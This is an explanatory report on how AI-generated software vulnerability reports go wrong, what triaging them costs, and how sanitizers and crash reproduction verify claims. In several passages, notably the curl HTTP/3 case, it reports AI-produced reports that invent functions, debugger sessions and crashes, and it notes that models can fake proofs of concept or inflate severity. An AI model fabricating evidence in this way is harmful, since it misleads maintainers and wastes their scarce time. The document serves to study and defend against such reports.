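# False positives and the cost of checking AI-reported software vulnerabilities

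## What a vulnerability report claims and what it costs to check

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files or running code on someone else's computer. Whoever finds one usually reports it to the developers so they can fix it before attackers exploit it. Finding and writing up a flaw used to be slow, skilled work, which kept the number of reports down. Language models have made both steps faster and easier. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. Some reports produced with language models describe flaws that do not exist, and many describe real defects that no attacker could use. Picking out the dangerous flaws still takes time from the few people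 who know the code.

### From report to fix

The finder (or reporter) may be a professional researcher, a hobbyist using a chatbot, or a company running a scanning system, which is a model plus the tools, prompts and stages that make it search code for vulnerabilities. A triager does the triage, which means deciding whether the reported problem is real, new and a security matter, and how severe it is. Maintainers write and release the software, and in open-source projects they often do the triage too. Some organisations run a bug bounty programme, which pays finders for accepted reports.

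Bounty programmes often go through a platform such as HackerOne, which can triage reports first for its customers. When it does, a HackerOne analyst suggests a severity and an award for each valid report, then passes it to the customer, who may well check it again. *HackerOne Process*, from the handbook of the code-hosting company GitLab, tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's validation.

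curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, detailed how the project handles vulnerability reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), on his blog daniel.haxx.se. Someone on the seven-person security team answers a new report, on average within the first hour. Several members then study the claim, question the reporter and run any test code. Most reports go no further. For the small fraction that do, the team and the reporter agree on a severity and write a patch. They work out which versions contain the flaw and which change introduced it, and they draft a public advisory. About a week before the next release, the team warns the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day it publishes the fix, the advisory and a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.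 curl's current disclosure policy keeps most of these steps, but the team now privately handles only flaws at the two highest of its four severity levels.

CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers, and curl is the authority for its own code. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) separate determining that something is a vulnerability from assigning it a number and managing its record. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's criteria quote the programme's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. The Foundation adds that the programme deliberately avoids strict rules for many edge cases and leaves them to the authority's judgement. Two competent people can therefore agree on the facts about a defect and still disagree about whether it should get a CVE number.

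### The claims inside a report

A triager has to check at least six things in a typical report, even though it looks like a single claim, for instance that a certain function lets a malicious server run code on the user's machine.

1. The code exists. The function, file or option must be there in the version under discussion. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, showed a report about a function that curl does not have, complete with an invented debugger session and an invented crash.

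2. The defect is real. The security vendor Contrast Security ran an AI scan on one of its test applications and looked into two findings that the scan had rated critical. Both alleged SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. The first pointed at a query with properly bound parameters, which is the standard defence against exactly that attack.

3. The defect is reachable, meaning that input under an attacker's control can trigger it in a real deployment. Contrast's second finding failed here. The code did paste a string into a query without checking it, a habit worth avoiding, but the string was a constant in the program's own source. No outsider could change it.

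4. The defect crosses a security boundary. Triggering it must give the attacker something they did not already have. Elastic makes this an explicit step of its triage: who is the realistic attacker, and what can that person already do? A flaw that only an administrator can trigger, and that only gives them powers administrators hold anyway, adds next to nothing. In the same spirit, curl's policy excludes attacks by someone who can already write to the directory where curl saves files.

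5. The defect has the stated severity. curl's team weighs how hard the flaw is to trigger, which settings and platforms it needs, and what an attacker gains. The answer decides how urgently people work and, at curl, whether they work in secret. A report can be right about everything else and still pull maintainers away from something worse.

6. Nobody has reported it before. Duplicates multiply when many people point the same tools at the same code. HackerOne's *Report States* extends the label to separate reports that a single fix resolves.

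Some of these checks take much longer than others. Searching for a function name takes seconds, while tracing every way outside data could reach that function may take an afternoon. The fourth check also requires knowing how people deploy the software, which the source code does not contain. A proof of concept, an input or program that triggers the reported flaw, can quickly settle the first two checks but helps much less with the fourth.

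HackerOne's labels for closed reports distinguish between different ways a report can fail. A finder loses ten reputation points for spam and five for a "not applicable" report, which contains no valid, reproducible issue. An "informative" report contains valid information but calls for no action, often because the organisation accepts the risk, and the finder loses no points for it. For a duplicate, the finder can lose five points or gain two, depending on the outcome of the original report. The finder gains seven points for a resolved vulnerability.

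"False positive" has more than one meaning. In the plain sense, it is a reported vulnerability that is not one, which covers any report that fails one of the first four checks. Duplicates and real vulnerabilities with inflated severity are not false positives in this sense, though both use up triage time. Many people use the term more narrowly, for reports with no defect behind them. They would count a real defect without security consequences, which the curl project calls "just a bug", as a correct finding. The definition can change the false positive rate so much that a rate quoted without one is close to useless. In a batch of 45 AI findings that Stenberg discussed in *curl on OSS-Scanner* on daniel.haxx.se, 11% were vulnerabilities and 91% were real defects.

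### Precision, recall and base rates

Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct. Recall is the share of existing vulnerabilities that a system finds or, for a filter that sorts findings afterwards, the share of correct findings that it keeps. Measuring precision is laborious but straightforward, since somebody only has to check the findings. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a count of every vulnerability in the code, including those nobody has found, and such a count exists only for test sets with known flaws.

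The false alarm rate is the share of sound code that the system wrongly flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of findings that are wrong, and the two can be very far apart. The base rate, the share of the code that really is vulnerable, connects them:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. The numerator counts the true findings, and the denominator counts both the true and the false ones.

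Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. A scanning system detects 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, so it flags 9 vulnerable functions and about 200 sound ones. A triager must then check about 209 findings, of which only 9 are real. The system's precision is about 4%, even though its developer could truthfully advertise 90% detection and a 2% false alarm rate.

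Even if the system found all 10 vulnerable functions, precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 31%. For a finding to have at least an even chance of being real, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one sound function in 1,100.

The base rate also falls as a project repairs its code. If the maintainers fix the 9 vulnerabilities and another finder runs a system of the same quality, that system has one target left and still produces about 200 false findings. Precision drops below half a percent, although the tool has not got any worse. Well-kept software is therefore the hardest place to get a clean list of findings. (The arithmetic treats every function as equally likely to cause a false alarm, which real code will not respect, but the direction holds.)

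Triagers can use base rates to decide how much evidence a report needs. Elastic knows from past reports what share it has accepted in each category of vulnerability. The share is in single digits for some categories and above 50% for others, and Elastic's triage system requires stronger evidence where it is low.

The figure usually available to a project that receives outside reports is the confirmation rate, the share of those reports that the maintainers accept as vulnerabilities. It resembles precision, but it also depends on which reports finders choose to send and how strict the maintainers are, so it can fall even if the tools have not become worse.

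### The cost of one confirmed vulnerability

Every finding costs time to check, and only the real ones repay it. For a scan whose findings all get a human check, the cost is:

cost per confirmed vulnerability = (scanning cost + number of findings × hours each × hourly wage) / number confirmed

Stenberg's October 2026 slides quote a widely repeated example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in fees to the model's provider and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high-severity. At 30 minutes of a security engineer's time per finding, checking them all would cost about $128,000, which implies 1,780 hours of work at a wage of about $72 an hour.

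The original is a post on the vendor's own site, Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, which confirms the wage of $150,000 a year with overheads, or about $72 an hour. It also gives details that the slide omits. The scan used the simplest of the three set-ups Contrast tried, a general-purpose model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with basic instructions, much like something an analyst might build as a side project. Contrast chose an application that had already been through years of other security tools, bug bounties and annual professional penetration tests, so that the easy findings would be gone. By the base-rate argument, that choice also lowers precision. The $128,000 is a projection based on half an hour per finding, Contrast's estimate of a "conservative" triage time, and the post does not describe anyone working through all 3,560 findings. Contrast concedes that many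 of them were not worth triaging.

Contrast Security has a stake in the answer because it sells a product that watches applications while they run. The post ends by recommending that approach, and the company reuses the tests in its marketing material. Some of its counts also seem inconsistent. In a second test, on 50,000 lines of code, three scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, or 63 in total. Contrast reports 59 distinct findings, 42 of them from only one scanner and 3 from all three. If the other 14 came from two scanners each, the total should be 79. Contrast may have merged similar findings in a different way, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy in the post. The $128,000 is best read as a worked example that uses a plausible wage and a real count of findings, rather than a measurement of what triage costs.

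The half hour is the assumption that matters most. Elastic puts a typical bounty report at 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time, so Contrast's figure is at the low end of that range. Stenberg's numbers are much higher. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on daniel.haxx.se, he wrote that each report to curl occupies three or four people, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours each, which works out at 1.5 to 12 hours of labour. His 2026 slides put assessment at "hours to days per issue" and add that better reports take longer. (A claim about a function that does not exist falls apart at once, whereas a plausible one needs a proper investigation.)

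The table shows Contrast's example recalculated for several triage times. Contrast did not publish how many of the 3,560 findings were real, so the formula's denominator is unknown. The last column uses the 4% precision of the hypothetical program above, which would mean about 142 confirmed vulnerabilities.

| Hours per finding | Total hours | Labour at $72 an hour | Cost per confirmed vulnerability, if 4% are real |
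|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Contrast) | 1,780 | $128,000 | $900 |
| 1 (top of Elastic's range) | 3,560 | $256,000 | $1,800 |
| 4 | 14,240 | $1.03 million | $7,200 |
| 12 (top of curl's 2025 range) | 42,720 | $3.08 million | $21,600 |

If each finding takes four hours to check, checking all the findings from one $315 scan costs more than a million dollars and takes one engineer nearly seven years.

Nobody would spend four hours on every finding in a raw scan. Someone has already judged a report to curl worth sending, while scanner output includes many findings that an engineer can discard on sight. The average time per finding still depends heavily on those that survive the first look. If an engineer dismissed 90% of Contrast's findings in ten minutes each and spent a working day on each of the rest, the total cost would be about $244,000, with more than four-fifths of it going to the findings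 that took a day. Checking only the 1,000 high-severity findings, at half an hour each, would reduce the cost to $36,000. But that means trusting the severity rating, the fifth claim on the list, before anyone has checked it, and Contrast found that this same set-up gave very different risk scores to functionally identical code.

Triage time can also change which scanner is the better buy. Contrast also tried a set-up with a specialised agent for each class of vulnerability, which produced better findings. From a partial run, the company estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 with triage included. It concluded that this was not very different from the cheap scan's $128,000. Subtracting the fees leaves roughly $22,000 to $43,000 for triage. If that also assumes half an hour per finding, taking four hours instead would multiply it by eight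 and bring the total to about $220,000 to $450,000, less than half of what the cheap scan would cost on the same terms. Better findings probably take longer to check, which would narrow the gap. Still, the more triage adds to the total, the more it makes sense to spend on the scan.

The formula leaves out the work that follows confirmation. This includes the patch, which Stenberg says is usually quick, as well as the advisory, the CVE and the work of everyone who must then install the update. The formula also assigns a monetary value to hours for which many maintainers are never paid. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote in 2025 that his colleagues on the security team do not, and that some might have only three hours a week for the project, which is as long as one report takes at the top of his range.

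## How AI-reported flaws turn out to be wrong

How long a triager needs to reject a false report depends largely on what is wrong with it. Reports that cite nonexistent code are the easiest to refute. If a report overlooks a check or documented convention elsewhere in the program, the triager needs longer to find it. Showing that no attacker can reach a real defect is harder still. Exaggerated consequences can be the hardest to settle, because the defect is real and the disagreement is about likelihood.

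### Invented code and crashes

In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg uses a report about a nonexistent function as an example of slop, the maintainers' word for AI-generated reports with no substance. It matches a report that curl received through HackerOne in May 2025, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025). That report described an attack on HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. A malicious server could supposedly corrupt curl's memory by declaring two data streams within a connection dependent on each other, and might then run code on the user's machine. Stenberg told a conference audience that the report had looked legitimate and that he had "wasted far too much time" on it, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

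evilginx placed the crash in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, which does not exist in curl. The name is plausible, because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a careful triager would search that library too. Next comes a session in a debugger, a tool that halts a program so that a developer can inspect its memory. evilginx listed the commands to type and printed the crash under the heading "Expected Output", so even on its face this is no record of something that happened.

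The made-up register contents are more cleverly chosen. A register is a small storage slot inside the processor, and evilginx gave one the hexadecimal value 4141414141414141. The hexadecimal code for the letter A is 41, and the malicious server in the report sends long runs of As. Finding those As in a register is the classic sign of overwritten memory, so it is also an easy detail to imitate.

The instructions would probably have failed anyway at the first step, which is to patch a separate library. The patch's header gives the number of added lines as nine, but the patch contains five, and the version-control program Git normally rejects a patch with wrong line counts. The author's name is left blank, and the impact summary contains only the digit 1.

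### Checks and conventions outside the function

A false finding is harder to dismiss when the code it describes exists and the model has read that part of the code correctly. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported a memory leak in the function create_cache, which does reserve memory and can return early without releasing it. But when create_cache fails, its caller, zs_create_pool, jumps to a clean-up routine that releases the memory a few calls later. To refute the finding, a triager has to trace the failure into the caller and then through the clean-up code.

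Another example comes from the text editor Vim, which has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. A model matched the first of two consecutive calls to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version, but no single build of Vim contains both.

Some reported flaws are wrong because the code relies on a convention instead of a check. In the multimedia project gpac, certain functions guarantee a valid pointer if callers use them as intended, so the callers do not test for a null one. The code analyser CodeQL, which searches for fixed patterns and contains no language model, gave 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers in gpac. Li and colleagues attributed 4,827 of them to this convention. A language model that has seen the calling code but not the convention can make the same mistake. Such a report is harder to settle than one that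 names a function that does not exist, because the triager is relying on what the developers intended, and the reporter can reply that the intended design is unsafe.

### Real defects with smaller consequences than claimed

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) defines a flaw as exploitable only if it gives an attacker a new capability on a deployed system, such as reading files or running code. A proven defect may not meet this definition because the test that triggered it ran with privileges no attacker would have, or because other protections in the system block the attack. Some defects, such as one that exposes a single byte of memory, are too small to be much use alone.

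In Contrast Security's SQL example, a constant string was enough to show that outsiders could not exploit the reported flaw. This is rarely so easy to show for an operating system. AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, found a memory error about 26 years old in FreeBSD's networking code. In *System Over Model*, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported a working test that triggers the overflow. He wrote that whether it could be exploited in practice appeared to depend on the configuration, and he left that judgment to FreeBSD's security team. To conclude that it could not be exploited, the team would have to rule out every configuration that people plausibly use.

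This kind of error is common. About four in five of the 45 AI findings that Stenberg discussed were "just a bug".

A real vulnerability can also have a doubtful severity rating. In one case, curl's library uses memory it has already released. According to curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), an application must first set one of two "extremely rarely used" options, then reset the connection handle, then dispose of it. Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1197* (2026), an entry with the same description in the Julia programming language's security database, rates the flaw critical at 9.8 out of 10. That rating is for an easy attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by the user. It isn't evidence of how an AI-assisted finder would have rated the flaw, but it shows how poorly a score can match the conditions in an advisory.

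Finders have their own reasons to claim high severity. The former curl bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Brockmeier quotes Stenberg as saying this is why "every report is labeled critical". A finder can also ask a model to make the problem sound horrible.

### Why models report flaws that are not there

In spring 2026, after months of trying other models, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Mythos Preview is a restricted Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names two main sources of noise.

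One cause of false reports is the models' bias towards finding something. A model asked for bugs returns some even when the code has none. Many are hedged with words such as "possibly" or "could in theory", and these vastly outnumber the solid findings. Cloudflare considers this bias reasonable for exploration but ruinous for a triage queue, because somebody has to spend time dismissing each speculation. Cloudflare also deliberately tunes its scanning system to over-report so that it misses fewer bugs, which adds to the noise. Mythos Preview's findings were less hedged than those of earlier models and often included a proof of concept, though Cloudflare gives no error rates for any of the models.

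Cloudflare's other factor is programming language. It saw consistently more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++. Programs in these languages handle memory directly, so they can read or write outside a buffer. Rust, a memory-safe language, rules out most such errors when the program is compiled. A likely reason for the extra false positives is that many ordinary lines of C would be dangerous without a check elsewhere in the program, and an AI that overlooks the check will report a flaw that doesn't exist.

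Li and colleagues, however, found higher error rates in Java, which is memory-safe, than in C and C++. OpenAI's coding tool Codex was wrong in 32% of its Java findings and 9% of its C and C++ findings. For Claude Code, the shares were 82% and 74%. These results are weak evidence against Cloudflare's observation, because the researchers looked for different kinds of flaw in each language and Codex produced only 22 findings in each. The observation may hold for memory errors without being a general rule about languages.

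Models can also report a flaw in safe code because it resembles a familiar vulnerability. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave more than 25 models a short Java program that seems to put a user's input into a database command. The program places the input between two harmless constants in a list, removes the first item, and then reads the second of the two that remain, which is a constant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost track of the positions and wrongly reported that the program reads the user's input. Several small, cheap models got it right, as did the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The test used only one snippet from a well-known exercise set, which is too little to rank the models.

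### False alarms on patched code

A model that relies on resemblance will probably keep flagging code after someone has repaired it. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that, according to independent researchers, AI that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible vulnerabilities in patched, correct code. They do not name the researchers, but the description fits a test that Fort had published eight days earlier. Schneier and Lie mention AISLE later in the essay, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Schneier among the experts who quoted Fort's article.

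Fort ran the test because a reader, Chase Brower, had noticed a small model reporting a vulnerability in the patched version of a FreeBSD function. The original function copies data from the network into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. Fort gave six inexpensive models the vulnerable version and the patched one, three times each. All 18 runs on the vulnerable version found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the patched version also reported one. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right every time. According to some of the false reports, an attacker could bypass the new check with a negative length, which is impossible because the length is unsigned.

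"Nearly every real bug" overstates the result, which was one bug found 18 times. Fort concedes that his prompt probably nudged the models towards looking for vulnerabilities. The code-scanning company Semgrep goes further in *Needles and haystacks*, saying that reliable detection took a precise description of how the flaw works. In its own trial, no model reliably identified the flaw even when shown only the right function. If the prompt helped that much, it may also have encouraged the false alarms, since a model primed to find a length error would look for one in the patched version too.

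In *System Over Model*, Fort repeated the comparison with a scanning system that reads the whole file and reviews its own findings. For the three models that took part in both tests, false alarms on the patched code fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, and detections fell from nine to six. This time he counted only reports of the original flaw, so the score left out other false findings in the same file, which anyone checking the output would still have to read. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models, and the scanner let through so many false positives that they buried the real bug.

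*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the problem extends beyond one function and to newer models. It tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from 104 C and C++ projects. One agent searched the function and its repository for dangerous statements. A second agent then confirmed each candidate, ruled it out or marked it uncertain. Even after this second check, the models confirmed flaws in 23% to 61% of the patched functions. Opus 5.5 did best overall, but it judged both functions correctly in only 42% of pairs.

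Their inspection of the patches suggests why models still flag repaired code. In 113 of the 200 functions, the patch left every exploitable statement unchanged, and the developers had usually added a check in front of it. A model that detects a dangerous copy operation will still detect it after the repair, so it must also detect the new check to avoid a false positive.

These percentages would be misleading as estimates for ordinary code. False alarms should be rarer there, because a patched function is about as similar to a vulnerable one as sound code can be. Pinzger and colleagues also count every flaw confirmed in a patched function as false, although a patch may fix one problem and leave another. Shakevsky and colleagues describe such a case in telnetd, a program for remote logins. Its developers patched a flaw that let attackers take full control of a machine, but the patch did not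 filter the input thoroughly enough, and a second CVE appeared four weeks later. Under this scoring rule, a model that correctly flagged the patched telnetd would have been marked wrong.

### How much unfiltered output is wrong

Li and colleagues measured what a maintainer would see if the tools' reports were not filtered. They ran the tools on 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of Linux, Vim and the automation server Jenkins. In a separate test, they counted how many of 265 known vulnerabilities each tool found. The table combines their C, C++ and Java results for two general coding tools and CodeQL.

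| Tool | Findings in 24 projects | Share false | Known vulnerabilities found, of 265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 44 | 20% | 165 (62%) |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 131 | 79% | 192 (72%) |
| CodeQL (no language model) | 6,874 | 85% of the 829 checked | 37 (14%) |

Systems built specifically to find vulnerabilities did no better on false positives than Claude Code. One of them, IRIS, has a model write specifications for CodeQL and then review the results. With GPT-4, 98% of its checked Java findings were wrong, and with GPT-5.4, 79% were.

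Codex judged whether each finding was correct, including its own findings. The researchers checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five true and five false findings for each tool in each project. Codex never had more than five of either in any project, so a full sample would have included all 44 of its findings, and Codex judging its own findings is probably a smaller problem than it first appears. The standard for correctness is a bigger limitation. None of the study's eight causes of error covers a real defect that no attacker could exploit, so such defects were most likely counted as true findings. The share that maintainers would accept as vulnerabilities could be much lower.

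Claude Code found more of the known vulnerabilities than Codex, but only in Java. In C and C++, Codex found 66 and Claude Code found 65, so Claude Code's extra false alarms there came with no gain in detection. Li and colleagues link the false alarms to how much each tool investigated before reporting. Codex searched files or ran commands about 32 times for each finding it reported. Claude Code did so about 21 times, and often reported suspicious code before tracing the data. In 43 of its 103 false findings, Claude Code mistook a harmless operation for a dangerous one. In another 20 it failed to follow the code between functions, and in 19 it overlooked a safeguard or clean-up step.

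Claude Code costs $1.77 in model fees per finding and Codex costs $2.93, but the fees per correct finding are about $8.30 for Claude Code and $3.70 for Codex. Adding Contrast's half hour of triage per finding, at $72 an hour, raises the cost of each correct finding to about $177 for Claude Code and $49 for Codex. Both models are now several releases old, and the gap may be due as much to how each company set up its tool as to the models.

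### Why invention became rare and misjudged context did not

By October 2026, Stenberg said that curl was receiving few slop reports, and that the reports it did get were "technically correct" but often wrong about security. He summarized that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

No one has isolated the cause, but a change in how people use the models explains much of it. A chatbot working from memory can invent a function, whereas a tool with repository access has to open a file and point to a line. Li and colleagues sorted 5,896 false findings by cause without needing a category for invented code. Newer systems also run their own tests. At Cloudflare, Mythos Preview wrote code to trigger a suspected bug, compiled it, ran it, and revised its hypothesis if nothing happened. Such testing catches many imaginary crashes before anyone reports them, although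 a model can also fake a proof of concept.

Incentives may have played a part at curl, which removed the reward for sending junk reports when it ended its bounty in early 2026. Stenberg initially doubted the effect, writing on 4 February that early data suggested it "may not make much difference".

Source code and crashes don't show who controls the input in a real deployment, or what that person can already do. Cloudflare got better answers by asking separately whether code is faulty and whether an outsider can reach the fault. For a flaw in a shared library, it sends one agent into each program that uses the library to trace the path of outside input. Cloudflare can do this because it has the code of its own programs, but the maintainers of a public library cannot see most of the programs that depend on it. Written rules about whom to trust with what are also often missing. Shakevsky and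 colleagues found that the systems they tested lacked precise definitions, so they had language models infer the boundaries from the official documentation.

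## How a proof of concept and a sanitizer crash check a claim

If a report includes an input that is supposed to make the program fail, a triager can run it and see whether the failure happens, without having to follow the report's argument. This usually takes seconds of machine time, while checking a written claim takes a person half an hour or far longer. A long, fluent, but baseless report takes no more effort to reject this way than a clumsy one, and people read only the reports whose inputs cause the failure.

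The saving depends on having an oracle, an automatic test that decides whether a claimed finding counts as correct. C and C++ developers have had good oracles for memory errors for more than a decade, in the form of sanitizers, which add checks to a program during compilation. If the program performs a forbidden operation, such as reading outside a buffer, the checks stop it and report the error.

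### How AddressSanitizer catches a memory error

A C program that writes past the end of a buffer overwrites whatever lies next in memory, but it often keeps running. It may crash much later in unrelated code, or not at all. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the faulty access. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) reports that the tool had already found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser.

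AddressSanitizer tracks which memory a program may use. For every 8 bytes of the program's memory, it keeps one byte in a separate area called shadow memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all 8 bytes, and a value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many, counting from the first. A negative value means that all 8 are off limits, or "poisoned", and the specific value indicates why.

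AddressSanitizer also puts a poisoned gap, or redzone, on either side of each block of memory that the program reserves, so an access slightly past the end lands in the gap. When the program releases a block, AddressSanitizer poisons the whole block and holds it back from reuse for a while, so a later attempt to use it also hits poisoned memory.

The compiler then inserts a check before each read or write. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), a guide from a security consultancy, shows the machine code for it, which is only a few instructions long. For an access to address a, the program first finds the shadow byte s:

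location of s = (a / 8, rounded down) + a fixed offset

An access of k bytes within one group of 8 may go ahead if s = 0 or if

(a mod 8) + k ≤ s

The left side is the position of the last byte the program is trying to access, counted from the start of the group. A negative s always fails the test. If the test fails, the program prints a report and exits with a non-zero code, which signals an error to the operating system.

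AddressSanitizer's checks slow a program down by 73% on average, according to Serebryany and colleagues. The manual page for the tool in Clang, a widely used C compiler, says the slowdown is typically twofold. Trail of Bits puts it at about twentyfold for Valgrind, an older tool that needs no recompiling. A twofold slowdown is small enough for testers to run millions of inputs.

### Reading an error report

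*Using Address Sanitizer with clang* (Felicijan, 2026) gives a harmless example with its full output. The program reserves 10 bytes on the heap, the area from which programs request memory while running. It then uses the standard function strcpy to copy in a 42-character sentence, which takes 43 bytes because every C string ends with a zero byte. The table explains the main lines of the sanitizer's report, with dots marking omitted text.

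| Line in the report | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x7c04d25e001a` | The kind of error, and the first forbidden byte |
| `WRITE of size 43` | The program was writing, not reading, and wanted to write 43 bytes |
| `#0 ... in strcpy` | The function that was running when the program stopped |
| `#1 ... in main ... main.c:10:5` | The place that called strcpy: line 10, column 5 of main.c |
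| `0 bytes after 10-byte region` | The forbidden byte comes directly after a 10-byte block |
| `allocated by thread T0 here: ... main.c:6:15` | Line 6 reserved that block |
| `fa fa 00 02 fa fa` | The shadow bytes around the error |
| `ABORTING` | The program ended |

The two lines that begin with # are part of the stack trace, which lists the functions that were active when the error occurred, innermost first. A developer can usually go straight from the trace to the faulty line.

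The shadow bytes confirm the rest. The value fa marks a heap redzone, so the block has poisoned memory on both sides. The 00 covers the block's first eight bytes and the 02 covers the last two. The forbidden address a is the third byte in the group marked 02, so a mod 8 is 2. Even a one-byte write there fails the check, because 2 + 1 = 3 is more than the shadow value of 2.

Felicijan's program contains a second error that is not in the report. After the copy, the program frees the block and then writes to it again. AddressSanitizer stops at the first error because, according to Clang's documentation, memory corruption can make later reports misleading. After dealing with the first error, a triager therefore has to run the input again to find the next.

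The crash proves that the overflow is real, but no attacker could exploit it because the sentence this program copies is fixed in its source code.

### What a sanitizer misses

Clang's manual page states that AddressSanitizer "does not produce false alarms". Trail of Bits agrees, provided that the developer uses it properly, but names one exception. If only some parts of a program contain the checks, the shadow memory can be out of date and the tool can report an error for a valid access. Even when the error is real, the crash may be "just a bug" rather than a vulnerability.

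A run without a crash proves much less than a crash does, because AddressSanitizer misses some memory errors. It surrounds blocks of memory with off-limits areas called redzones, but an access that skips over a redzone can land inside another valid block and go undetected. It puts no redzones between the fields of a single data structure, so it misses an overflow from one field into the next. It can also miss errors in programs that reserve one large block and divide it up themselves.

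Other sanitizers detect other kinds of errors. MemorySanitizer catches the use of memory that the program has not yet written to. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations that the language leaves undefined, such as division by zero and some integer overflows. ThreadSanitizer looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. *Finding races and memory errors with LLVM instrumentation* (Iskhodzhanov, Potapenko and colleagues, 2011) presented ThreadSanitizer alongside AddressSanitizer.

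### From one crash to a checked finding

A crash in a bug report could be invented, depend on something odd about the reporter's computer, or come from a flaw other than the one reported. A triager can rule out most of these possibilities in six steps, nearly all of which a script can run.

1. Build the reported version with the sanitizer that fits the claimed flaw. A report about code that does not exist fails here. So does one about a combination that no build contains, such as the Vim finding that mixed a Windows function with a Haiku one. Building every library with the same sanitizer avoids the false alarms that Trail of Bits describes.

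2. Run the input in a clean container, an isolated environment that holds the program with its normal settings and nothing left over from earlier runs. This excludes crashes that come from a modified library or a strange configuration on the reporter's side. evilginx's instructions began with a patch to a separate library, and at this step the triager would have asked why an attacker could count on that patch. The container also limits the damage if the proof of concept is itself malicious.

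3. Record the exit code and the stack trace. The triager now has first-hand output, so invented debugger sessions no longer matter. The trace should pass through the function that the report blames. An exit code is not enough by itself, because a program that correctly rejects a damaged file may also return a non-zero code.

4. Repeat the run. Memory layout and the timing of threads change from one run to the next, and a test machine can simply run out of memory. Repetition excludes one-off failures of the machine. It also guards against rejecting a real flaw that shows itself only sometimes. If a flaw causes a crash in 30% of runs, ten runs will catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An occasional sanitizer report is still evidence of a real defect.

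5. Run the same input on the patched build, if one exists. An input that crashes the old build and not the new one has very probably hit the flaw that the patch repairs. This excludes crashes from some other flaw that the input happened to meet on the way. The two builds should differ only in the patch, since an unrelated change could also stop the crash. A new report has no patch yet, so for new flaws this step has to wait until the maintainers have written one, and they can then use it to test their repair.

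6. Merge duplicates by stack trace. A script reduces each trace to the type of error and the first few functions, leaves out the memory addresses, which vary between runs, and groups the crashes that match. This keeps fifty inputs that trigger one flaw from looking like fifty flaws.

The number of functions to compare is a matter of judgement. In Felicijan's report the innermost function is strcpy, so a script that compared only the first line of the trace would merge every strcpy overflow in a program into one finding. A script that compares the whole trace can split one bug into many findings, because a faulty function can have twenty callers and each produces a different trace. Scripts usually skip standard functions such as strcpy and compare the next few. The triager can also test HackerOne's single-fix rule for duplicates directly by rerunning all the collected inputs on the patched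 build. Those that no longer crash are probably duplicates.

### How crash and coverage feedback guide a model

Writing an input that triggers a flaw can be harder than spotting the flaw, because the input must pass every format check on the way to a faulty function deep inside a program. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes PAGENT, an agent built for this task. PAGENT receives a program's source code and the location of a suspected flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the program there.

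Before the language model starts, conventional analysis software finds the chain of functions that leads from the program's entry point to the suspect line. It also identifies the condition that the input has to violate, such as an index staying within the size of a buffer. The model reads the code, writes a candidate file and submits it to a build of the program with a sanitizer. If the program crashes, the model has succeeded. If not, the model receives the running time, the entry point that the test used and the coverage (the share of each function's lines and branches that ran). It then revises the file and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

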